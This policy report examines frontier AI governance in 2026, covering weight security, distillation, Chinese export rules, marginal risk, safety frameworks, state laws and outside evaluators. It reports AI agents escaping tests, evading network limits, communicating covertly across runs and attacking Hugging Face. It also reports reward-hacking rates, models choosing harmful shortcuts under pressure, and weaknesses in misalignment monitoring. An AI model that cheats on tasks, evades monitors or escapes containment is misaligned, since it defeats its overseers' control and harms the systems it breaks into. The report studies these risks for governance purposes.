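A developer that wants to keep its weights from a determined rival state needs the fifth level, which Nevo and colleagues thought would probably require help from national security agencies. The third level may be enough to guard against misuse by criminals.

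The Bureau of Industry and Security's Diffusion Rule would have required companies to store covered weights on dedicated devices, in data centres that met a demanding federal standard and passed an outside assessment every year. The server areas could not have had windows. Companies would also have had to vet staff and run a programme against insider threats.

The most distinctive requirement limited how fast data could leave. Companies had to work out the output rate each interface needed for its legitimate purpose and block anything faster. Any interface whose permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months had to be narrow and carefully reviewed, such as a service that only answers questions. Extracting the 2-terabyte model in six months would take a rate of about 127 kilobytes per second. A thousand users who each received 200 bytes of text per second would together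 exceed that rate, so a popular service could not rely on the rate limit alone.

Limits on outgoing data slow hackers and dishonest employees who try to steal the weights, and they would also slow a model that tried to copy itself out of its developer's control. In this way, weight security helps address loss of control, though it does nothing about harm the model could do from inside the company. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025 as part of a security standard aimed mainly at non-state attackers.

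The rule's conditions applied to weights stored outside the United States, so they would have done little to prevent theft from a data centre in Virginia. The laws in force in 2026 cover developers more directly but are much vaguer. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. Neither law specifies which kinds of attacker a developer must be able to stop, so a company could comply with security far below RAND's fifth level.

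The value of stolen weights depends on what the thief could get legally. If a free model will match the stolen one in three months, a criminal gang gains a head start of about three months. Weights that a developer keeps for internal use could be worth much more, because they may be further ahead of anything public. A rival state might also learn how its competitor builds models, and that knowledge would remain useful after the stolen model was out of date.

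### Distillation

Distillation can transfer a model's abilities even if its weights stay secure, because the developer of another model needs only the first model's outputs to train on. A company selling access has to provide those outputs to its customers, and it may struggle to tell ordinary customers from developers who are collecting training data.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 32 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of a 15-trillion-token pre-training run. That is too little to replace pre-training, but it could still be valuable afterwards, when a developer uses a smaller number of good examples to teach a model to reason or write software.

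MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that the White House made a broader accusation in April, alleging industrial-scale distillation campaigns from China. In July, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, the White House science adviser said that Moonshot "may have" run a covert platform for distilling American models, a more cautious statement than some accounts suggest. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and American officials have a political interest in attributing Chinese progress to copying. The accusations may still be true, but even accurate figures for accounts and exchanges would not show how much of a model's ability came from distillation.

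Distillation is also common and often legitimate. A company may distil its own large model into a cheaper one, or pay for permission to distil someone else's. The committee objects to fraudulent accounts, proxy networks and breaches of a developer's terms of service (Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*). A developer can respond by checking customers' identities, limiting suspicious use and hiding the model's detailed reasoning. Each measure makes copying harder but causes honest customers some inconvenience, and an organised buyer can still spread its questions over many accounts.

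The Diffusion Rule left distillation possible, since it did not prohibit foreign customers from using covered models through an online service. A rival state with its own chips and researchers can partly substitute distillation for stolen weights, so perfect weight security would reduce the risk by less than it seems. A small gang gains less from distillation because it would still need a capable model to train.

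### China's draft controls

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government has more power than the US or the EU over whether their successors stay open. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including the malware tools mentioned earlier, to its list of controlled exports. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the draft signalled a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open-weight models.

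ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that, under China's draft rules, exporting a large model's weights, source code or core training methods would need a licence if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or number of users. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the model must also have been trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security or social stability. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* instead treats training on such data as a separate trigger for the licence requirement. The rules would cover far fewer models under the Straits Times' reading.

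The compute condition matters little for now. ChinaTalk cites estimates that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵. Four of the released models had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. Chinese developers often keep training compute low by using few active parameters. By the standard formula, a 2-trillion-parameter model with 50 billion active parameters would need only 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. A condition based on total parameters covers such a model, but a developer could avoid it by building a slightly smaller one.

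The draft would restrict open release much less than these conditions suggest. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that open-source projects would get automatic licences once they registered. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models online. The ministry allowed a month for comments. Exporters must register covered transfers until the final list takes effect.

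Still, a government that issues automatic licences can stop issuing them. The Indian Express opinion piece argues that Beijing is creating a control it can use later. CNAS cites a Reuters report that the ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with a ban on public release among the options. The ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control and prevent misuse. Commercial motives seem at least as important, because the wider list covers chip designs and solar technology, which have little to do with misuse.

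If Beijing did stop new releases, the best open model would soon be American and, on the benchmark comparison described earlier, about six months behind the closed frontier instead of three. That would delay criminals by roughly three months if American developers kept publishing at the same pace. But before a ban took effect, it could give criminals new models sooner. ChinaTalk points out that exempting weights that are already public gives developers a reason to release new models before the rule is final.

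### The House report on Chinese models

American policy has focused on who uses Chinese models after release. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, Anysphere built a model for its coding tool Cursor on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models (Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*).

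These companies have ordinary commercial reasons for their choices. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when customers buy access online. In August, 60 percent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that routes work to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The share across the economy is unknown because OpenRouter's data exclude models that companies run on their own machines.

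The report combines several dangers that need different remedies. It warns that American companies could come to depend on Chinese suppliers, as some telephone companies came to depend on Huawei equipment. It also warns that a model might behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss. Uren finds the second argument vague because any AI system could have hidden faults. DoorDash, for example, already treats its models' outputs as untrusted and checks the actions proposed in them.

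Policy can affect both dangers more easily than it can affect the spread of the weights. The chairmen recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems, contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also want companies to list the AI components in their products. Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. These measures do very little about misuse, because criminals will ignore a ban that companies with customers and government contracts will usually obey.

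The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) presents more worrying evidence on misuse, citing an American developer's finding in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks on its own. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee says that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would take a few thousand dollars of computing. Zhipu was already on a US trade blacklist, which limits what American companies may sell to it but does not stop anyone from downloading its model.

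The committee also describes attacks on several South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to press reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals can use such models, but not whether the attacks would have failed without one.

### What a release adds

Answering that question means estimating marginal risk, which is what a released model adds to the tools people already have:

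marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The contribution of open release to risk should be measured by what the model adds to the tools attackers already have, including search engines, older open models and closed models that they can trick or reach through a stolen account. A model that can explain how a virus spreads adds almost nothing if a textbook explains it equally well, but one that can correct a novice's mistakes throughout a difficult experiment could add a lot. Few misuse incidents are documented in enough detail to make this comparison. For the Korean banks, investigators would need to know what else the attacker could have used, and whether he ran the DeepSeek model himself or used it through an online service. If he used a service, the open weights may not have mattered.

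An open model can be riskier than an equally capable closed one. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban accounts and fix safeguards that people get around. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards, and nobody else sees their requests. But many criminals already get past the safeguards of closed models, so the difference in risk is smaller than it would be if those safeguards always worked.

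Marginal risk also depends on what other developers do. Suppose existing tools give criminals a 2 percent chance of carrying out a major attack each year, and either of two new models, or both together, would raise it to 3 percent. If both models come out in the same week, each developer can truthfully say that its own release added nothing because the other model was available anyway, even though the two releases together raised the risk by half. A regulator with authority over both should count the full percentage point, but one that can stop only the first release would gain almost nothing from stopping it.

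Small steps create a similar problem. Ten releases might each add a tenth of a percentage point and look harmless compared with the one before, but together they add a full point. The Diffusion Rule had this weakness because it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. The exemption avoided pointless controls on abilities that were already public, but each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

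The permanence of a release matters more for biological weapons than for most cyberattacks. A released model becomes less useful for hacking as defenders fix the flaws it can find, except in old systems that nobody maintains. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen, however, does not become less useful this way.

### For and against openness

Releasing weights openly has benefits that a closed service cannot fully reproduce. Researchers with the weights can examine a model's internal workings, repeat one another's experiments and test whether its safeguards survive retraining. *Deep Ignorance* ran such tests on models trained on filtered data, which would have been very difficult through a chat interface. Outside research like this can help reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because it does not depend on a developer's willingness to reveal its own failures.

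Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, makes a case based mainly on competition. It argues that open weights lower prices and let customers adapt models, control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the chips that customers run these models on, but the House investigation found companies choosing open models for much the same reasons the letter gives. Open weights also benefit defenders, as Moonshot argues.

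Concentration of power is an even stronger argument for open release. If three or four companies own all the best models, their executives and the governments above them can decide who may use them. The June 2026 letter showed that this is a practical concern. At a summit that month, President Macron of France warned Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about an America able to "turn off the switch". Open release addresses this concern because nobody can switch off a downloaded model. Experts in the Saeri survey also considered power centralisation a serious risk, so openness may reduce one danger while increasing another.

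Open release does not spread power evenly, however. Most people cannot afford to train a leading model or run many copies of one, so those with the most chips keep a large advantage. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* adds that Europeans who adopt Chinese models uncritically may replace one dependency with another. They could keep using copies they had already downloaded, but would still rely on Chinese developers for better models.

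The case for restricting release is that it cannot be undone if the developer later finds a danger. A developer that waits six months and finds no danger can still publish. Even the industry letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Testers also cannot foresee every tool or dataset that users will later add to a model, so a release that looks safe with the methods of 2026 has to stay safe with those of 2030. If one user among millions wants to cause mass casualties and the model makes that possible, the benefits to all the others may not justify publishing it.

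Restricting access to weights works best against small groups that could not train such a model themselves. It also slows rival states. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a US government analysis, describes how these states can use published models in military and intelligence work and learn from their design. Restriction matters less when the rival already publishes its own models. Keeping weights closed also lets a developer shut down a dangerous model after release, but only if the developer notices the problem and acts.

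Neither argument justifies one rule for every model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers in which how freely a developer can publish a model depends on a rigorous assessment of its risks. In practice, a developer could first offer a model through a monitored service, then give vetted researchers the weights, and publish them only if neither stage revealed a serious danger. For most models, which add little to what is already available, the delay could be short or unnecessary. The tiers would be most useful for models that clearly extend what attackers can do in biology or hacking, and would need the leading Chinese developers to take part.

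The United States has not taken this approach. The White House finished a voluntary system for reviewing AI models in August 2026, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that it apparently leaves out open-weight models. Review would be most useful for those models, because publishing the weights is the only decision that neither the developer nor the government can reverse.

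## Developers' safety commitments and the laws that followed them

Developers long followed their own rules when making safety decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights. Since 2025, three American states have turned some of the companies' safety promises into law.

### From Seoul to Sacramento

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below them. The companies chose their own thresholds, and breaking the promise carried no penalty.

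Anthropic had published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes how such policies work. The developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then assigns the model a risk level based on the results and promises not to release the model until the safeguards for that level are in place.

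California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made this arrangement enforceable. It requires large frontier developers, defined by training compute and revenue, to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it uses and how it handles dangers from models it uses only internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the company's own framework.

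Breaking a promise can therefore now cost a company money as well as embarrass it, but the law lets the company decide what to promise. Suppose one developer writes that it will never release a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, while another writes that it will take test results on that risk into account. If both released such a model, the first would break the law and the second almost certainly would not. A company can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

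SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, because it may be the only one that knows about the event.

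New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

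| Matter | What the laws fix | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | It must exist and be public, and the developer must follow it | The thresholds, the safeguards and how firmly to word them |
| Incidents | A deadline of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Whether an event meets the definition, at least at first |
| Outside review | An annual audit in Illinois from 2028 | Before then, whether to allow a review and by whom |
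| Release | Publication of information about the model | Whether the model is safe enough to release |

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would take 0.2 percent of a year's revenue from a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share from the largest developers. Such a fine would do little to deter a company that expects to earn billions from an early release.

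Other lawsuits may worry companies more. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### Equal abilities, different behaviour

To measure the causal weight of developer norms, one would compare equally capable models from companies that behave differently. The closest thing available is a test by Gray Swan, an AI security startup, which launched a public tracker of its results in December 2026. It measured reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to score well on a task without doing it. Across 25 scenarios, the rates were very different:

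| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

When Neon came out in November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, behind Fable 5.2 and Astra. So three similarly ranked frontier models differ tenfold in how often they cheat. An agent with 50 chances to cheat each day would cheat about once every two and a half days at Astra's rate and four times a day at Neon's.

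Developers influence this behaviour through training. Suppose a model learns to program by being rewarded when its code passes a set of checks. If it can edit the checks, it may collect the reward without fixing the code, and further training then strengthens the habit. A developer can look for such cases, repair the checks and withhold the reward, but this takes staff time that could have gone into making the model more capable. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that this habit can be a large source of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* reports that Anthropic research published in August found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

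But company norms cannot explain all of the difference. Google made both Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Flash cheated almost eight times as often. Flash is from an earlier generation and from Google's cheaper line of models, so Google may have improved its training since then or taken less care with Flash. More capable models may also cheat less because they can do more tasks properly.

Signing the Seoul commitments made no obvious difference either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) all signed them in 2024, and their models are at both ends of the table. The commitments concern catastrophic risks and don't mention this kind of cheating, so the comparison doesn't test compliance. But it suggests that an analyst would learn more from how a company trains its models than from which declarations it has signed.

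A company can also be more careful about some risks than others. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3 percent for one of Nvidia's open-weight models. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. But its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat a test that ranks OpenAI first.

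*Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes an earlier experiment, PropensityBench, in which an agent could use a safe method that kept failing or a harmful shortcut that worked. On average, models chose the shortcut 18.6 percent of the time without pressure and 46.9 percent under pressure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, reached 79 percent, while the small open-weight model Qwen 3 8B reached 75.2 percent. OpenAI's o3 chose the shortcut only 10.5 percent of the time under the greatest pressure, so capability evidently did not determine how a model behaved.

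But o3's rate rose to 40.3 percent when the experimenters gave the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name, even though they told the models what the tool did. Much of o3's good behaviour was apparently a reaction to alarming words. Low cheating rates in Gray Swan's scenarios may likewise overstate how well a model behaves in situations that look less like a test.

### Why Anthropic's risk was low

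The best outside assessment of catastrophic risk, a far more serious problem than cheating on a programming task, gives developer norms much less credit. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as intended, contributed less.

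Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

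The structure of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) fits this reading. The company first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without anyone noticing. It claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in the worst case, where a model has hidden misalignment in everything it does.

Gray Swan and METR can both be right, because good conduct reduces risk more when a model is more capable. Very roughly, the risk that a model causes a catastrophe is the chance that it can, times the chance that it tries, times the chance that nobody stops it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 1 percent, 10 percent and 50 percent, so the risk is 0.05 percent. Training that halves the chance of trying lowers the risk by 0.025 percentage points. If the chance that the model can cause a catastrophe rises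 to 50 percent and the other two stay the same, the risk is 2.5 percent, and the same training lowers it by 1.25 points, fifty times as much.

On this view, developer norms made a modest difference for the models of mid-2026 and matter more with each more capable generation. Training methods and monitoring habits take time to develop, so a company cannot safely wait to start developing them until they matter most.

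*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but they built another within days of the tests restarting. The agents' limited abilities may have kept the damage small, but better monitoring could have ended the episode two months sooner.

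### Promises kept, revised and dropped

A norm reduces risk only while companies follow it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about eight promises made from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how would also score zero, so these figures measure openness at least as much as compliance. That difference may not matter much to an outsider deciding whether to trust a promise.

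Anthropic's policy has the longest record. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. *Obsolete* reports that in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without doing everything the promise required. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It also pointed out that the current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level, though that policy did not include the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise covered.

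Some revisions have clarified commitments rather than weakened them. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes changes in spring 2025 that specified when Anthropic would need stronger security, for example if a model could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons. A framework written in 2023 was bound to contain bad guesses about the models of 2026, and a company that could never correct them would end up with rules that no longer made sense.

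The third version of the policy, from 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. It also introduced regular risk reports, which METR could review. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who has criticised the company, says the company abandoned its earlier promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since the company can change its contents at any time.

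Calvin also says, in a list of complaints reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that this framework contains nothing binding on models used internally. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less in the framework it enforces. If Calvin is right, SB 53 may have made some promises firmer while encouraging companies to keep their more ambitious ones outside the framework it enforces.

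Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of his own, which includes delaying the release of Mythos, filtering biological material aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting SB 53. Mowshowitz accepts that the company gave up a lot by making these choices, though he thinks other considerations forced its hand in several cases. So companies sometimes keep their promises even when they lose a lot by doing so. The promise to stop unilaterally is different from these because the possible loss has no limit. A company can roughly predict what it will lose by delaying one product, but if it stops training, it could lose its place at the frontier for good.

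Companies can also fall short of their commitments unintentionally. Anthropic's August report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter for misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It deserves some credit for reporting the gap, which outsiders could hardly have found themselves.

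### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators are supposed to find such failures. In September 2026, as alarm over the Hugging Face incident spread, Amodei promised to give them permanent access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The arrangements that followed differ considerably. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, with those of Apollo Research, one of four assessors at OpenAI, from thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026):

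| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages; staff who are not pre-approved, unless OpenAI is involved |
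| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

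METR's first results from inside Anthropic show that these arrangements can produce unwelcome findings. The company's August report rated the risk from automated AI research as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A company that judges whether it has reached its own threshold has an obvious reason to conclude that it has not. Since its previous risk report, Anthropic had also updated the automated-research threshold that METR used, along with its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

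Readers of the companion study have to take more on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and described what was missing. The redactions may be entirely justified, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the danger. But the evidence that matters most for safety is often also commercially valuable, so disclosure and secrecy will probably conflict in every such assessment.

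No assessor can stop a training run or a release. The companies also choose their assessors, which CNA reports that experts see as a threat to independence. Rosenbacke and colleagues set out three steps towards real outside control. First, a company publishes who made each important decision and whether anyone challenged it. Next, a contract gives an outsider the power to stop the work. Finally, a law makes the arrangement permanent. Letting assessors in completes none of these steps, because it neither identifies who made each decision nor lets an outsider block it.

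### Who may speak, and who may agree

Outside assessors depend on what employees tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside assessor, but he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement.

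Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Either way, the company decided what was confidential and what staff could share with an evaluator, and other employees will have noticed what happened. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who take concerns about catastrophic risk to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company, but its list of recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR.

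David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned the same week. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Robinson's argument that the industry needs to look beyond specific rules to its culture, and agrees that people determined to get around a rule will manage it. This is a good reason to care about culture, but it makes regulation harder, because a legislature can order a company to publish a document far more easily than it can make a manager welcome bad news.

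Norms of slowing AI development can raise a different legal problem, which is antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

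The suit may well fail, since several executives can express similar opinions in public without having made an agreement. But it points to a real difficulty for a company willing to slow down, which wants assurance that its rivals will too. An agreement among rivals to hold back their products is the kind of thing antitrust law exists to prevent. Governments could reduce this obstacle without a new safety law. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

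### Fast norms and slow laws

Norms can change much faster than laws. METR had six people working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's promise, whereas the audits that Illinois voted to require in July 2026 do not begin until 2028. Norms also affect decisions that a regulator would struggle to see, such as whether engineers repair a faulty check during training or follow up strange network traffic. The RAND panel's preference for voluntary standards over mandatory ones makes sense for practices like these, which are still changing and which officials do not yet know how to specify.

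A company can also drop a promise as quickly as it made one, and a change of leadership, a funding shortage or a strong rival product could each be enough. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what they called super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message as telling companies to police themselves. The accord had some effect, because OpenAI cited it when it announced its assessors. But OpenAI was also falling short of the stronger promise Altman had made in September, which nobody could enforce.

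A law can preserve a norm after enthusiasm for it fades. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare 50 older safeguards from other fields and find that almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision, for instance, started as an agreement among the banks it covered and became binding later. Embedded assessors could develop in the same way, and Illinois could draw on the practice of 2026 to decide what an audit should examine. If a legislature waits too long, however, developers may drop their stronger promises before it can write them into law.

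Many governments are not ready to take over safety oversight from developers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them better at setting up institutions than at testing models or verifying what companies say. Fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. In the other countries, officials are unlikely to know about a failure that a developer doesn't disclose.

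The damage that absent or careless companies do depends on the route to harm. Each company that improves its monitoring reduces the overall risk of a model escaping its developer's control, whatever the others do. But with misuse, as with data filtering, one careless developer can undo much of what the careful ones achieve, especially if it publishes its models' weights.
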